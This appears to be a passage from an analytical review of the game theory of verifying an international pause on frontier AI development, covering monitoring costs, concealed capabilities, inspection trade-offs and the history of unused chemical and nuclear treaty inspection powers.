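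Inspection rules written for the start of a pause can therefore become useless later, even if inspectors follow them. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to find violations within a year. If the follower starts a secret advance at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before that. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart. Limiting chip purchases as well as chip use should also help, although Gan treats compute growth as given and doesn't examine this option.

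### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
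| Copying is 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | can't start |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | can't start |
| Leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |

Reducing the cost of monitoring helps most. If that cost is halved, the rivals can sustain cooperation almost to the end of the pause. The limit is 31.8 months, only because after that the scheduled restart would come before a secret advance could succeed.

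Each month between a finding and a restart shortens the window by a month. The main example assumes that a country restarts at once. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. If a country had to build before it could restart, even a four-month delay would bring Gan's date forward to about month 4. Countries that kept adding data centres during the pause wouldn't need new ones, but they might need time to move customers off the chips or to reach a political decision.

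Closer rivals have less time to respond. If the lag stays at six months but the follower has more compute of its own, it depends less on copying. In the extreme case mentioned earlier, the follower has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so the two countries could agree to a pause only if monitoring were much cheaper. Halving the price would be enough, because the shortest workable window would then fall to 3.45 months, which is less than 4.4.

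The size of the lead is therefore a poor guide to how long a pause can last. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to Gan's six, but that gap doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from copying. The 81% in the main example comes from the model's calibration, not from measurement.

If the two countries start level, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Unequal stakes also matter, because a follower that expects only 45% of the control gains less from the pause. This makes cheating more attractive to it and brings the date forward to month 10.8.

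Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. Under this term, the follower does as much safety research as the leader, but only while both comply. In Gan's simulation of AI development, this matching lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% chance of catastrophe raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6 and moves the date to month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, and the benefit disappears if this raises the price of monitoring by more than 27%.

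The estimate also depends on how much a year of research improves safety, which nobody knows. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan argues that a safety guarantee has to hold at the lowest research productivity a regulator can't rule out. By that standard, negotiators shouldn't count on the extra six or seven months.

### How far to trust month 18.9

The 18.9-month figure comes from a worked example, and Gan doesn't present it as a forecast. Several of the inputs, including the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that describes its proposals as tentative. The payoffs have even less support. If governments valued full control at 8 rather than 4, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 50%, and the last supportable month would be about 11.

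The game also assumes milder risks of catastrophe than the simulation that supplies its catch-up times. In the simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, against 2.3% for a full 36-month pause. Using these risks in the game, Gan finds that the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. As safety research makes a race more survivable, the agreement becomes enforceable at month 6.1 but stops being so at month 10.4. The two countries would therefore have no credible threat to deter cheating during the first six months.

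Gan also tries a less dangerous scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart is then credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little more than a race that the agreement can be supported only to month 0.1, or to month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement therefore holds for a much shorter time than in the main example whether the risk is higher or lower. This seems to me the most serious reason for caution about the 18.9 months.

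Overtaking a paused leader might also not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but if the leader waits out the pause and restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps by coercing the leader or attacking its data centres. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower has no reason to cheat in this example.

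The model also assumes that findings are always true. If false alarms instead occur at the 1% monthly rate from the previous section, and the first one sets off a race, the shortest workable window rises to about 19 months. The actual window is 12 months, so the agreement can't start. If the parties settle most alarms through quiet clarification, the agreement can start, but it lasts only until about month 12.

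The price of monitoring includes only resources, not the harm that inspections could do to a country's security, which the next section discusses.

Even when countries pay for monitoring, both racing is still an equilibrium. If a country expects its rival to advance, pausing with the cheapest sufficient monitoring gives it an average payoff of about 0.73, before subtracting the cost of the monitoring, while racing gives it 1.0.

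Gan discloses that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped derive and check the algebra and wrote the calibration and simulation code, and says he checked all of it. The game is short enough to check by hand, and the four payoffs, both limits on monitoring and the 6.89-month window follow from the stated inputs. The main example's catch-up times come from the simulation code, where a mistake would be harder to notice.

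Some of the model's simplifications may make agreement look harder than it is. For example, the model ends after one round, but governments that expect to renew a pause have more to lose by cheating.

### Is cheating tempting at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the key assumption in Gan's model. The usual case for racing to superintelligence is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, so rational states must not let a rival get there first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for the leader.

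They describe three dangers. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. And if the project succeeds, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, which in the United States might mean the end of liberal democracy.

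If each state therefore prefers mutual restraint even to a successful race, C is higher than T and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which a state races only if it thinks its rival will. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. In the printed table, the side that holds back seems to get the 2, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. In the game described in the text, the side that races gets it, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too.

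Verification then only has to reassure each side that the other is holding back, and Katzke and Futerman think it could do this even if it were far from perfect. They expect little need for enforcement, because the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". In Gan's game, by contrast, a government that fully trusts its rival has an incentive to cheat.

In Gan's formulas, changing one probability is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone rises from 20% to a little over 34%, mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both countries.

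I don't think Katzke and Futerman show that governments would see it this way. The danger of a pre-emptive attack mainly applies to a project that the rival can see, while the incentive to cheat depends on the value of a hidden one. They reply that the size of the data centres would make such a project nearly impossible to hide, but then part of the deterrence already comes from detection. The danger to democracy is also a weak restraint on leaders who expect to hold the power.

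*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, gives each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone falls behind, and both race. This result is largely built into the payoff, which has no term for catastrophe. If the multiple is below 1, two countries that race equally fast come out better than two that pause, so the loss that makes this a dilemma has to come from reduced safety, which the formula leaves out.

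Aarne and Petrie's work on hardware-enabled guarantees lies between these positions. Their stability test, described in the previous section, allows for either kind of game and represents timing with a single number, the first defector's chance of winning. Gan's clock suggests that this chance would rise during a pause, so an agreement that passed the test when signed could fail it two years later.

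For modest prizes, their result is a little stronger than they say. If a win is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, their inequality implies that even a side certain to win would not defect once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 33%. They give the threshold as one divided by the value of winning, or 67%, which doesn't follow from the inequality.

Aarne and Petrie also compare chips that only prove what they have computed with chips that block forbidden computations outright. They think proof would probably make an agreement more stable. A state that secretly found a way round the blocks could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked, whereas rivals whose chips only had to prove what they had computed could respond at once. Gan's numbers support the concern about delay, since a restart that takes two months instead of none shortens the supportable period by eight months.

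They disagree with Gan about which country would be harder to persuade. In their model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning may refuse an equal agreement. If a win is worth 1.5, the leader joins only when the chance of catastrophe is above about 17%, though the follower could offer concessions to bring it in. In Gan's model, a stronger leader keeps its larger share of control during the pause, so the follower has less to gain. Which country is harder to persuade would therefore depend largely on whether a treaty preserved the leader's advantage or divided it between the two countries.

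A government negotiating a pause can't observe which of these games its rival thinks it is playing. If Gan's other numbers are held fixed, a rival that puts the danger of a secret advance at 40% needs only reassurance, while one that puts it at 30% needs deterrence. Both would say the same things in negotiations. Unless the government has good evidence of what the rival's leaders believe, it would have to plan its monitoring for a rival that needs deterrence.

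## Game theory: what changes when a rival hides its capabilities

In Gan's model, a country can advance in secret but cannot hide its strength. Each side knows how much compute the other has, how far behind it is and how long it would need to catch up. Gan says that uncertainty about capabilities would require a richer model. The calculations in the next three subsections add concealment to his example. They are not his results, and any doubts about his payoffs apply to them too.

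### Fewer violations come to light

At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating produces 0.0319 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of discovering secret training in time. If the rival moves that training to a site where findings come half as often, the chance falls to 17%. The rival then cheats, because a secret advance is worth 2.82 to it on average, compared with 2.5 for complying.

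Doubling the monitoring would bring the chance back to 32%, but it would cost each country 1.72, more than the 1.5 that the pause is worth to it. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to offset concealment is worth its cost only if concealment hides no more than about 43% of findings. If it hides more, the two countries would rather race than pay for that monitoring.

A cheater will choose the place where inspections are weakest, so the weakest inspections matter more than the average. If inspectors would catch 60% of violations at declared data centres but only 10% at undeclared ones, a cheater will use an undeclared centre and face a 10% chance of detection, however many declared centres the inspectors visit.

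Hiding also has disadvantages for a cheater. In the example, halving the rate of findings raises a cheater's payoff by about 0.32, so it would comply if the effort of hiding lowered its payoff by more than that. Monitoring can therefore deter violations it would rarely find, if it forces a cheater to work slowly at small, scattered sites.

### A hidden head start shortens the window

If monitoring works as designed but the rival needs only six months to catch up instead of 12, the chance of timely discovery again falls from 32% to 17%, because halving the window has the same effect as halving the rate of findings. Six months is also below the 6.89-month minimum that makes monitoring affordable in Gan's example, so extra inspections can't make the agreement work.

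A government could easily make this mistake. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind and moving at the same speed when the pause begins. The follower in his main example relies mostly on copying. Its own research is as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and it takes 12 months to catch up. Another follower copies nothing but has half the leader's compute, and it catches up in six months. Undeclared compute therefore matters even while it is idle, because it determines how fast a country could move later.

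The follower knows whether it is slower or faster, even if the leader can't tell. If the leader pays for monitoring that would deter a slower follower, a faster one works out that its risk of discovery is only 17% and cheats.

An agreement is still possible with some suspicion. Suppose the leader isn't sure which follower it faces and expects the faster one to cheat. If both countries pay for a fifth more monitoring, the leader would still sign and comply as long as it puts the chance of facing the faster follower below about 26%. Above that, no level of monitoring works, because enough monitoring to stop the leader from preferring to cheat as well would make the agreement cost it more than it is worth.

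### A hidden lead makes the response less attractive

In Gan's example, the country that complied expects half of the strategic control if it restarts after a finding, so its gain of 1.2 exceeds its loss of 0.8. With the other inputs fixed, the gain is 2.4 times the share it expects, so restarting is worthwhile only if that share is more than a third. At 30%, the country would gain 0.72 and lose 0.8, so it would do better to keep waiting.

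Whether a state wants to restart depends on what it believes about its rival. Suppose the state expects to get only 10% of the control if the rival has a hidden lead, and half otherwise. It no longer wants to restart once it puts the chance of such a lead above about 42%. Discovering a secret laboratory could itself raise the state's estimate above that level, since inspectors may also learn how good the laboratory's models are.

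If the rival hides its lead completely, the threat to restart the race stays credible, but the rival has less to fear from it. A cheater that expected two-thirds of the control in a race would get a payoff of 1.4 after discovery rather than 1.0. If its lead gave it no extra benefit during the pause, deterring it would take a 39% chance of discovery and response instead of 32%.

An undeclared data centre can cause all of these problems at once. If it halved both the rate of findings and the response window, the chance of timely discovery would be 9%, far below the 39% needed against a rival with that lead.

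### Why governments don't simply say what they have

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides value, there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it partly because each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent both. A weak state may exaggerate to get better terms, while a strong one may keep quiet because disclosure would help its opponent prepare.

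A government might overstate its AI models' capabilities to win a larger share of permitted compute, or understate them to avoid inspections, so its own account of its programme is weak evidence of either strength or weakness.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state that may be secretly building up its strength. Its rival receives imperfect evidence of the build-up and can attack before it is complete. If the rival could see the decision to arm, the threat of attack would deter the state from arming, and there would be no war. When the evidence is poor, the rival may attack a state that wasn't arming.

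In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise a related danger for the United States. Its adversaries might take preventive action because they believe American AI will soon threaten their survival, even if AI that could do so is not technically possible. They might also misjudge who controls American AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

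### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply with an agreement. In the paper's model, one state may arm and a second tries to find out whether it has. If the first state doesn't admit inspectors, the second has to rely on spies and satellites. Admitting them makes cheating easier to detect, but it also gives the second state information that would help it in a war or an arms race.

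A deal therefore has to be open enough to deter cheating, but not so open that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is workable, even though both sides would gain from ending the competition.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slow the response would be. In their model, monitoring is limited by the harm that disclosure does, whereas in Gan's it is limited by its cost, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible. A real AI agreement would probably face both limits. In Gan's example, after paying for monitoring, each country is better off than in a race by 0.64 at the start of the pause, 0.30 at month 12 and 0.04 at month 18. It would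 refuse inspections if the secrets they exposed did it more harm than that, so a risk it could accept in the first month might be unacceptable a year later.

Inspections could expose substantial secrets. To check what a data centre is training, inspectors might need to see the model's design, how the chips are connected and the security around them, all of which would be useful to a thief or saboteur. A state that has complied but has an unusually strong model may have the most to lose, and if it refused inspection, it would look the same as a state hiding a violation.

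Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence shows that a state's refusal of inspections can mislead. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they might reveal weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it couldn't trust Germany without them. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

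Coe and Vaynman find a severe trade-off at some point in each of the three rivalries they study, which together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. These governments also had other reasons to arm, and Coe and Vaynman don't measure how much of the spending was due to the trade-off.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine two properties of 24 military technologies. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

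| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspections reveal too much, but limits are possible: warships, aircraft |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Close inspection is needed but tolerable: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons |

States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone. Space technology moved into the zone over time. Satellites were few and specialised until about 1970, and the superpowers agreed to limit military uses of space. As satellites became more common and harder to tell apart from weapons, attempts to restrict anti-satellite weapons failed.

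Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be among the technologies with the best prospects for arms control, because they expect it to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. This is more plausible for the facility than for the work inside it, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. In Vaynman and Volpe's account, a technology is harder to distinguish if it can be converted quickly from civilian to military use, and AI chips could be converted very quickly.

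Their dataset doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreement limits them. But they warn against treating this lack of agreements as evidence for their theory, because states often had little to gain from limiting these technologies. Their study therefore contains no close precedent, successful or failed, for an agreement on AI compute.

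### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how revealing both sides' capabilities would affect the safety of a race to develop a dangerous technology. In the model, doing so makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

Two states start with different research capabilities, and each chooses a level of safety effort between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows a state down, so its performance in the race equals its capability minus its safety effort. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety effort and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η measures the enmity between the two states.

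In the model, the better performer doesn't always win. Its chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead counts. With a performance lead of 0.2, that chance is 60% when decisiveness is 2, 77% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: states know neither their own capability nor their rival's, they know only their own, or they know both.

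When each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, the danger comes mainly from weak states. A weak state expects to be behind and cuts corners on safety to catch up, while a strong state can be more careful. Because weak states sometimes win, a careless state may end up using the technology.

When both states' capabilities are public, the gap between them matters more. If the gap is large, the weaker state gains little by neglecting safety and the leader can take more precautions, whereas a small gap gives both a strong reason to take risks. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety effort is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one ahead by only 0.09 accepts 90%.

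Overall, public knowledge is safer when luck plays a large part in the race, but private knowledge is safer when small leads are decisive. In the main numerical example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. This number can't be applied directly to AI, because it depends on the scale used to measure capability, and nobody has measured the decisiveness of a real AI race on that scale.

States are at least as well off when none of them knows any state's capability, including its own, as when each knows only its own. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it is reluctant to try. This is mostly a theoretical baseline, since a government running an AI programme will have some idea of how capable the programme is.

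More decisive races are generally more dangerous, and a race may become more decisive as research gets more predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it worked faster and in secret.

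Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical examples are less convincing tests of the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims, but the claims were false, so it could not have proved them. The example also concerns how many missiles a state built, whereas the model is about how carefully a state develops a new technology.

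The space race fits better. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead and hurried to catch up. An American test failed that December, but a launch succeeded in January.

The model doesn't include treaties, and it takes what each state knows as given, so it can't show whether inspections would deter cheating. It does suggest that inspections could add to the danger if a pause collapses. By then they might have shown both countries that they are nearly equal, which is the worst thing for them to know if the race that follows is decisive. Negotiators could reduce this danger by having inspectors report only whether each side complies, without ranking the two sides' AI models, but each side would then know less about how soon the other could break out.

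### Deterrence by ambiguity

Concealment can sometimes prevent an arms build-up, as Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small state may or may not have dangerous weapons and can refuse inspections. A larger state that isn't sure may hesitate to attack, so the small state gets some of the protection of having weapons without building them. The larger state may also benefit from this ambiguity.

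An enforcing state can use ambiguity too. In Gan's example, a would-be cheater thinks its rival is equally likely to have a 17% or a 60% chance of catching it in time. The average, about 39%, is above the 32% threshold, so the would-be cheater complies. If it learned that the true figure was 17%, it would cheat. A government with poor intelligence therefore benefits from its rival's uncertainty, as long as the rival's average estimate of the chance of being caught stays above the threshold.

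If the rival thought the higher of the two possible chances of being caught was 40%, the average would be only 29%, and it would cheat whichever was true. A government that did have a 40% chance of catching it would then do better to prove it.

Uncertainty about the response can also help, but less. Suppose the cheater thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has a hidden reserve of compute, which would leave the cheater with only a quarter of the control in a race. The chance of discovery and response needed to deter cheating then falls from 32% to 28%.

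Patell and Guest see another benefit for a leading state. If its rivals were certain that it would soon have overwhelming power, they would find it hard to believe its promises not to use that power against them. If they doubt that such power is possible, or that the leader is close to it, weaker assurances may be enough to keep them from attacking.

Ambiguity is a poor basis for a verified pause, though. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small state gains protection by refusing inspections, but a treaty party that did the same would probably trigger the response the treaty is meant to prevent. A state that leaves its rival uncertain may also be attacked for weapons it doesn't have, as Debs and Monteiro's model shows.

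### The enforcer has secrets too

Some of a government's best tools for detecting or responding to a violation may depend on secrecy. For example, it may have a spy in a rival's laboratory, or know of a flaw in the rival's software that would let it shut down a data centre. These tools can't deter a rival that doesn't suspect they exist, but revealing them would allow the rival to remove the spy or repair the flaw.

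Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that a state weighs the political benefit of revealing a secret capability against the military advantage it would lose. The state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has substitutes or if its rival couldn't easily counter that capability. By this reasoning, a government might reveal that it can spot large data centres from their heat, which is hard to disguise, but not that it has an informant.

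The same problem arises after a violation. Allies may want proof before they agree to sanctions, and the accused government will probably deny the violation. Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of cheating can damage a state's ability to detect future cheating or weaken other states' reasons to comply. A government might therefore detect a violation and say nothing to protect its source. If rivals expected this, the response probability would fall even though the detection probability was high.

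Showing willingness to respond is easier than showing a secret ability to do so. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, model a state whose rival doubts that it would fight. The state can take expensive steps beforehand, such as military exercises, or stake its reputation on a promise that would be embarrassing to break. They propose that, before it knows how much a future dispute will matter to it, the state could instead commit to a rule for which visible steps it will take once it knows. Because the rule gives the steps their meaning, they don't need to be expensive, and the state can still back down. When governments can't make broken promises damaging enough to prevent bluffing, this gives the defending state a better result with less risk of war.

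A law could work this way for an AI agreement by linking an official assessment of how serious a violation is to visible preparations for restarting development. But a rival would learn from it only how willing the government is to respond. The law would not convince a rival that doubts whether a secret cyber weapon exists. A government would therefore do better to base its public threat on something its rival can count, such as declared chips that it could quickly return to training, and to keep any secret capability in reserve.

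## Historical record: enforcement powers that were rarely or never used

The calculations so far assume that someone carries out an inspection or a response when the evidence warrants it. Three enforcement powers in existing weapons agreements give some idea of how often that happens. Members of the treaty banning chemical weapons can demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory. The UN's nuclear inspectors can ask to see places that a government never declared. Until October 2025, a single government could bring back UN sanctions on Iran even if most of the Security Council objected.

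### What disuse can show

The historical record shows whether anyone used a power and what happened next, but not how many violations the power prevented, because a government that considers cheating and decides against it usually leaves no public trace. The best evidence of deterrence would be internal government records, such as the minutes of a meeting where ministers dropped a weapons plan because inspectors might find it, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

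An enforcement power may go unused because the treaty works or because nobody checks compliance, so the most informative cases are those where one government publicly accused another of cheating. If nobody used the power even then, deterrence can't be the explanation, because the accuser believed it had already failed. There may still have been a good reason not to use it, such as weak evidence or a milder tool that was enough. But other governments can see how the accuser responded, and that affects what they expect to happen if they cheat.

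These cases are also biased because they include only countries that cheated or were wrongly accused, so they provide little evidence about countries that never tried to cheat.

### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects the plants and stockpiles that members declare. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, including undeclared ones.

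*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) explains that any member can request a challenge inspection, whether or not the suspected violation affects it. The requesting state must give its evidence to the 41-member Executive Council, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if a three-quarters majority considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That majority is 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to block it.

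Under the treaty's verification annex, the OPCW gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the border. The state then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the area the accuser named, so five days can pass between notice and access. Inspectors may stay for 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees, and the state may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due 30 days after the inspection ends.

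This takes about 39 days from notice to report. That would leave time to respond even two years into Gan's hypothetical AI pause, when the response window is down to 5.7 months. The five days before access would be a bigger problem for AI, because an operator can delete a model's files in minutes, whereas traces of chemicals can survive a hurried clean-up.

What happens after the report is much less certain. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) notes that the council must review the report and address any concern about non-compliance, but that the treaty is vague about who decides whether a violation occurred. Trapp, who advised negotiators on the treaty and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the council to decide.

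The council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide anything of substance. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, but 14 members are enough to prevent the council from acting on the results. The full conference of members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures such as trade restrictions, or take a serious case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each have a veto.

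### No request in 29 years

Bertha found in 2021 that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. That was still true in July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any member requested an "investigation of alleged use", the treaty's procedure for a state that believes chemical weapons have been used against it. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (FDD, February 2026) again described the challenge inspection as never triggered. FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Accounts of the OPCW's annual conference that November mention requests for clarification but no challenge inspection.

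The inspectors do prepare for one. In May 2025, 13 of them practised sampling and evidence handling in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Member governments have prepared less. By the end of that month, 51 of the 193 had not named the border points where a team could enter, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies it could use, although the treaty requires both. These gaps in paperwork are small, but they could delay a team that has only days to reach a site. They also suggest that many governments don't expect inspectors to arrive at short notice.

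### Has disuse emptied the power?

Some governments appear to take challenge inspections seriously. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, and FDD lists the prospect of challenge inspections at Israeli nuclear facilities among the reasons. If that is right, a power that nobody has used helped keep a country out of the treaty. A member with a hidden chemical plant might be equally wary of it. But Israel was worried about its nuclear secrets, so this is better evidence for the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe than for deterrence of chemical weapons.

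Bertha worries that the power to request a challenge inspection could eventually lose its credibility and deterrent value if it continues to go unused. The first inspection would attract enormous political and media attention, and people would expect it to settle the matter. An inconclusive result could damage the whole procedure, which gives governments another reason not to request an inspection.

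American accusations against Iran suggest that this has already happened to some extent. According to FDD, the United States reported from 2011 that it could not certify Iran's compliance, and since 2018 it has formally found Iran in violation. The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018), a Reuters report, says the US ambassador told OPCW members in November 2018 that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs. Iran denies the accusations. The United States never requested a challenge inspection, although such inspections are meant for cases like an undeclared plant.

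FDD gives two main reasons why members hold back from requesting inspections. The accused state might refuse to let inspectors in, or it might retaliate by demanding inspections of the accuser's sites. The evidence may also have been too secret to take to the council, or too old, since much of the American case concerned weapons from the 1980s. In June 2025 Israel bombed an Iranian research complex where it said chemical weapons work was going on. Israel couldn't have requested an inspection because it wasn't a member.

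Other members investigated Syria through a series of new bodies rather than by requesting a challenge inspection. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under heavy pressure, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014. The UN Security Council added a joint team in 2015 to identify those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to give the organisation its own team to identify the perpetrators.

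That team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to correct its violations, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its voting rights. These results came slowly, and each new body required a political decision, which the existing power to inspect was supposed to make unnecessary. Trapp traces the deep split among OPCW members to the dispute over Syria and to the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have been part of its programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The right to inspect undeclared sites had existed throughout but had not deterred the Syrian government from hiding them.

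Sudan is the most recent case. In July 2026 the United States told the OPCW's council that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024 and called for inspectors to have immediate and unrestricted access, as reported in The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The United States had the right to request such an inspection itself under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it relied on public pressure and two rounds of its own sanctions.

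Four months later, OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said that no member had given her staff detailed information about the allegations, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). She asked members to share what they had, in confidence if necessary. Her staff have no power to start an investigation themselves, as OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains. Sudan denies the allegations. Its state news agency, SUNA, claimed in *Soudan* (2026) that the government had offered to receive experts and that Washington hadn't replied.

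The United States was also late with its OPCW dues. By October it had paid only 20% of its 2026 contribution, according to an expert cited in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The OPCW was short of a quarter of its budget and planned to pause operational work in December. The same expert said the shortage would prevent new investigations, including one in Sudan.

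Governments have publicly made serious accusations against at least four members, Iran, Syria, Russia and Sudan, but no one requested a challenge inspection. If a would-be violator started with no idea how likely a request was, after these four cases it would put the chance of one in the next case at about one in six. With the payoffs in Gan's example, deterrence requires a chance of at least 32%, even if every inspection finds the violation and a response always follows. The estimate is based on only four cases and doesn't cover other penalties, since Syria lost its vote and Sudan faced American sanctions without a challenge inspection.

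Some of the disuse is more reassuring, because Trapp finds that before the Syrian war the OPCW resolved many lesser breaches through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines set by the council. Members still use the milder procedures. On 5 March 2026, five European states sent Russia a formal request for clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the council about the matter again in May. Governments can expect questions from other members about small problems, but they have much less reason to expect a challenge inspection if they are hiding a weapons programme.

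### Special inspections and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. It mostly inspects sites those countries have declared. If it considers its information about a country inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover undeclared sites. The agency's board of 35 governments confirmed this right in 1992, after the Gulf War exposed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq.

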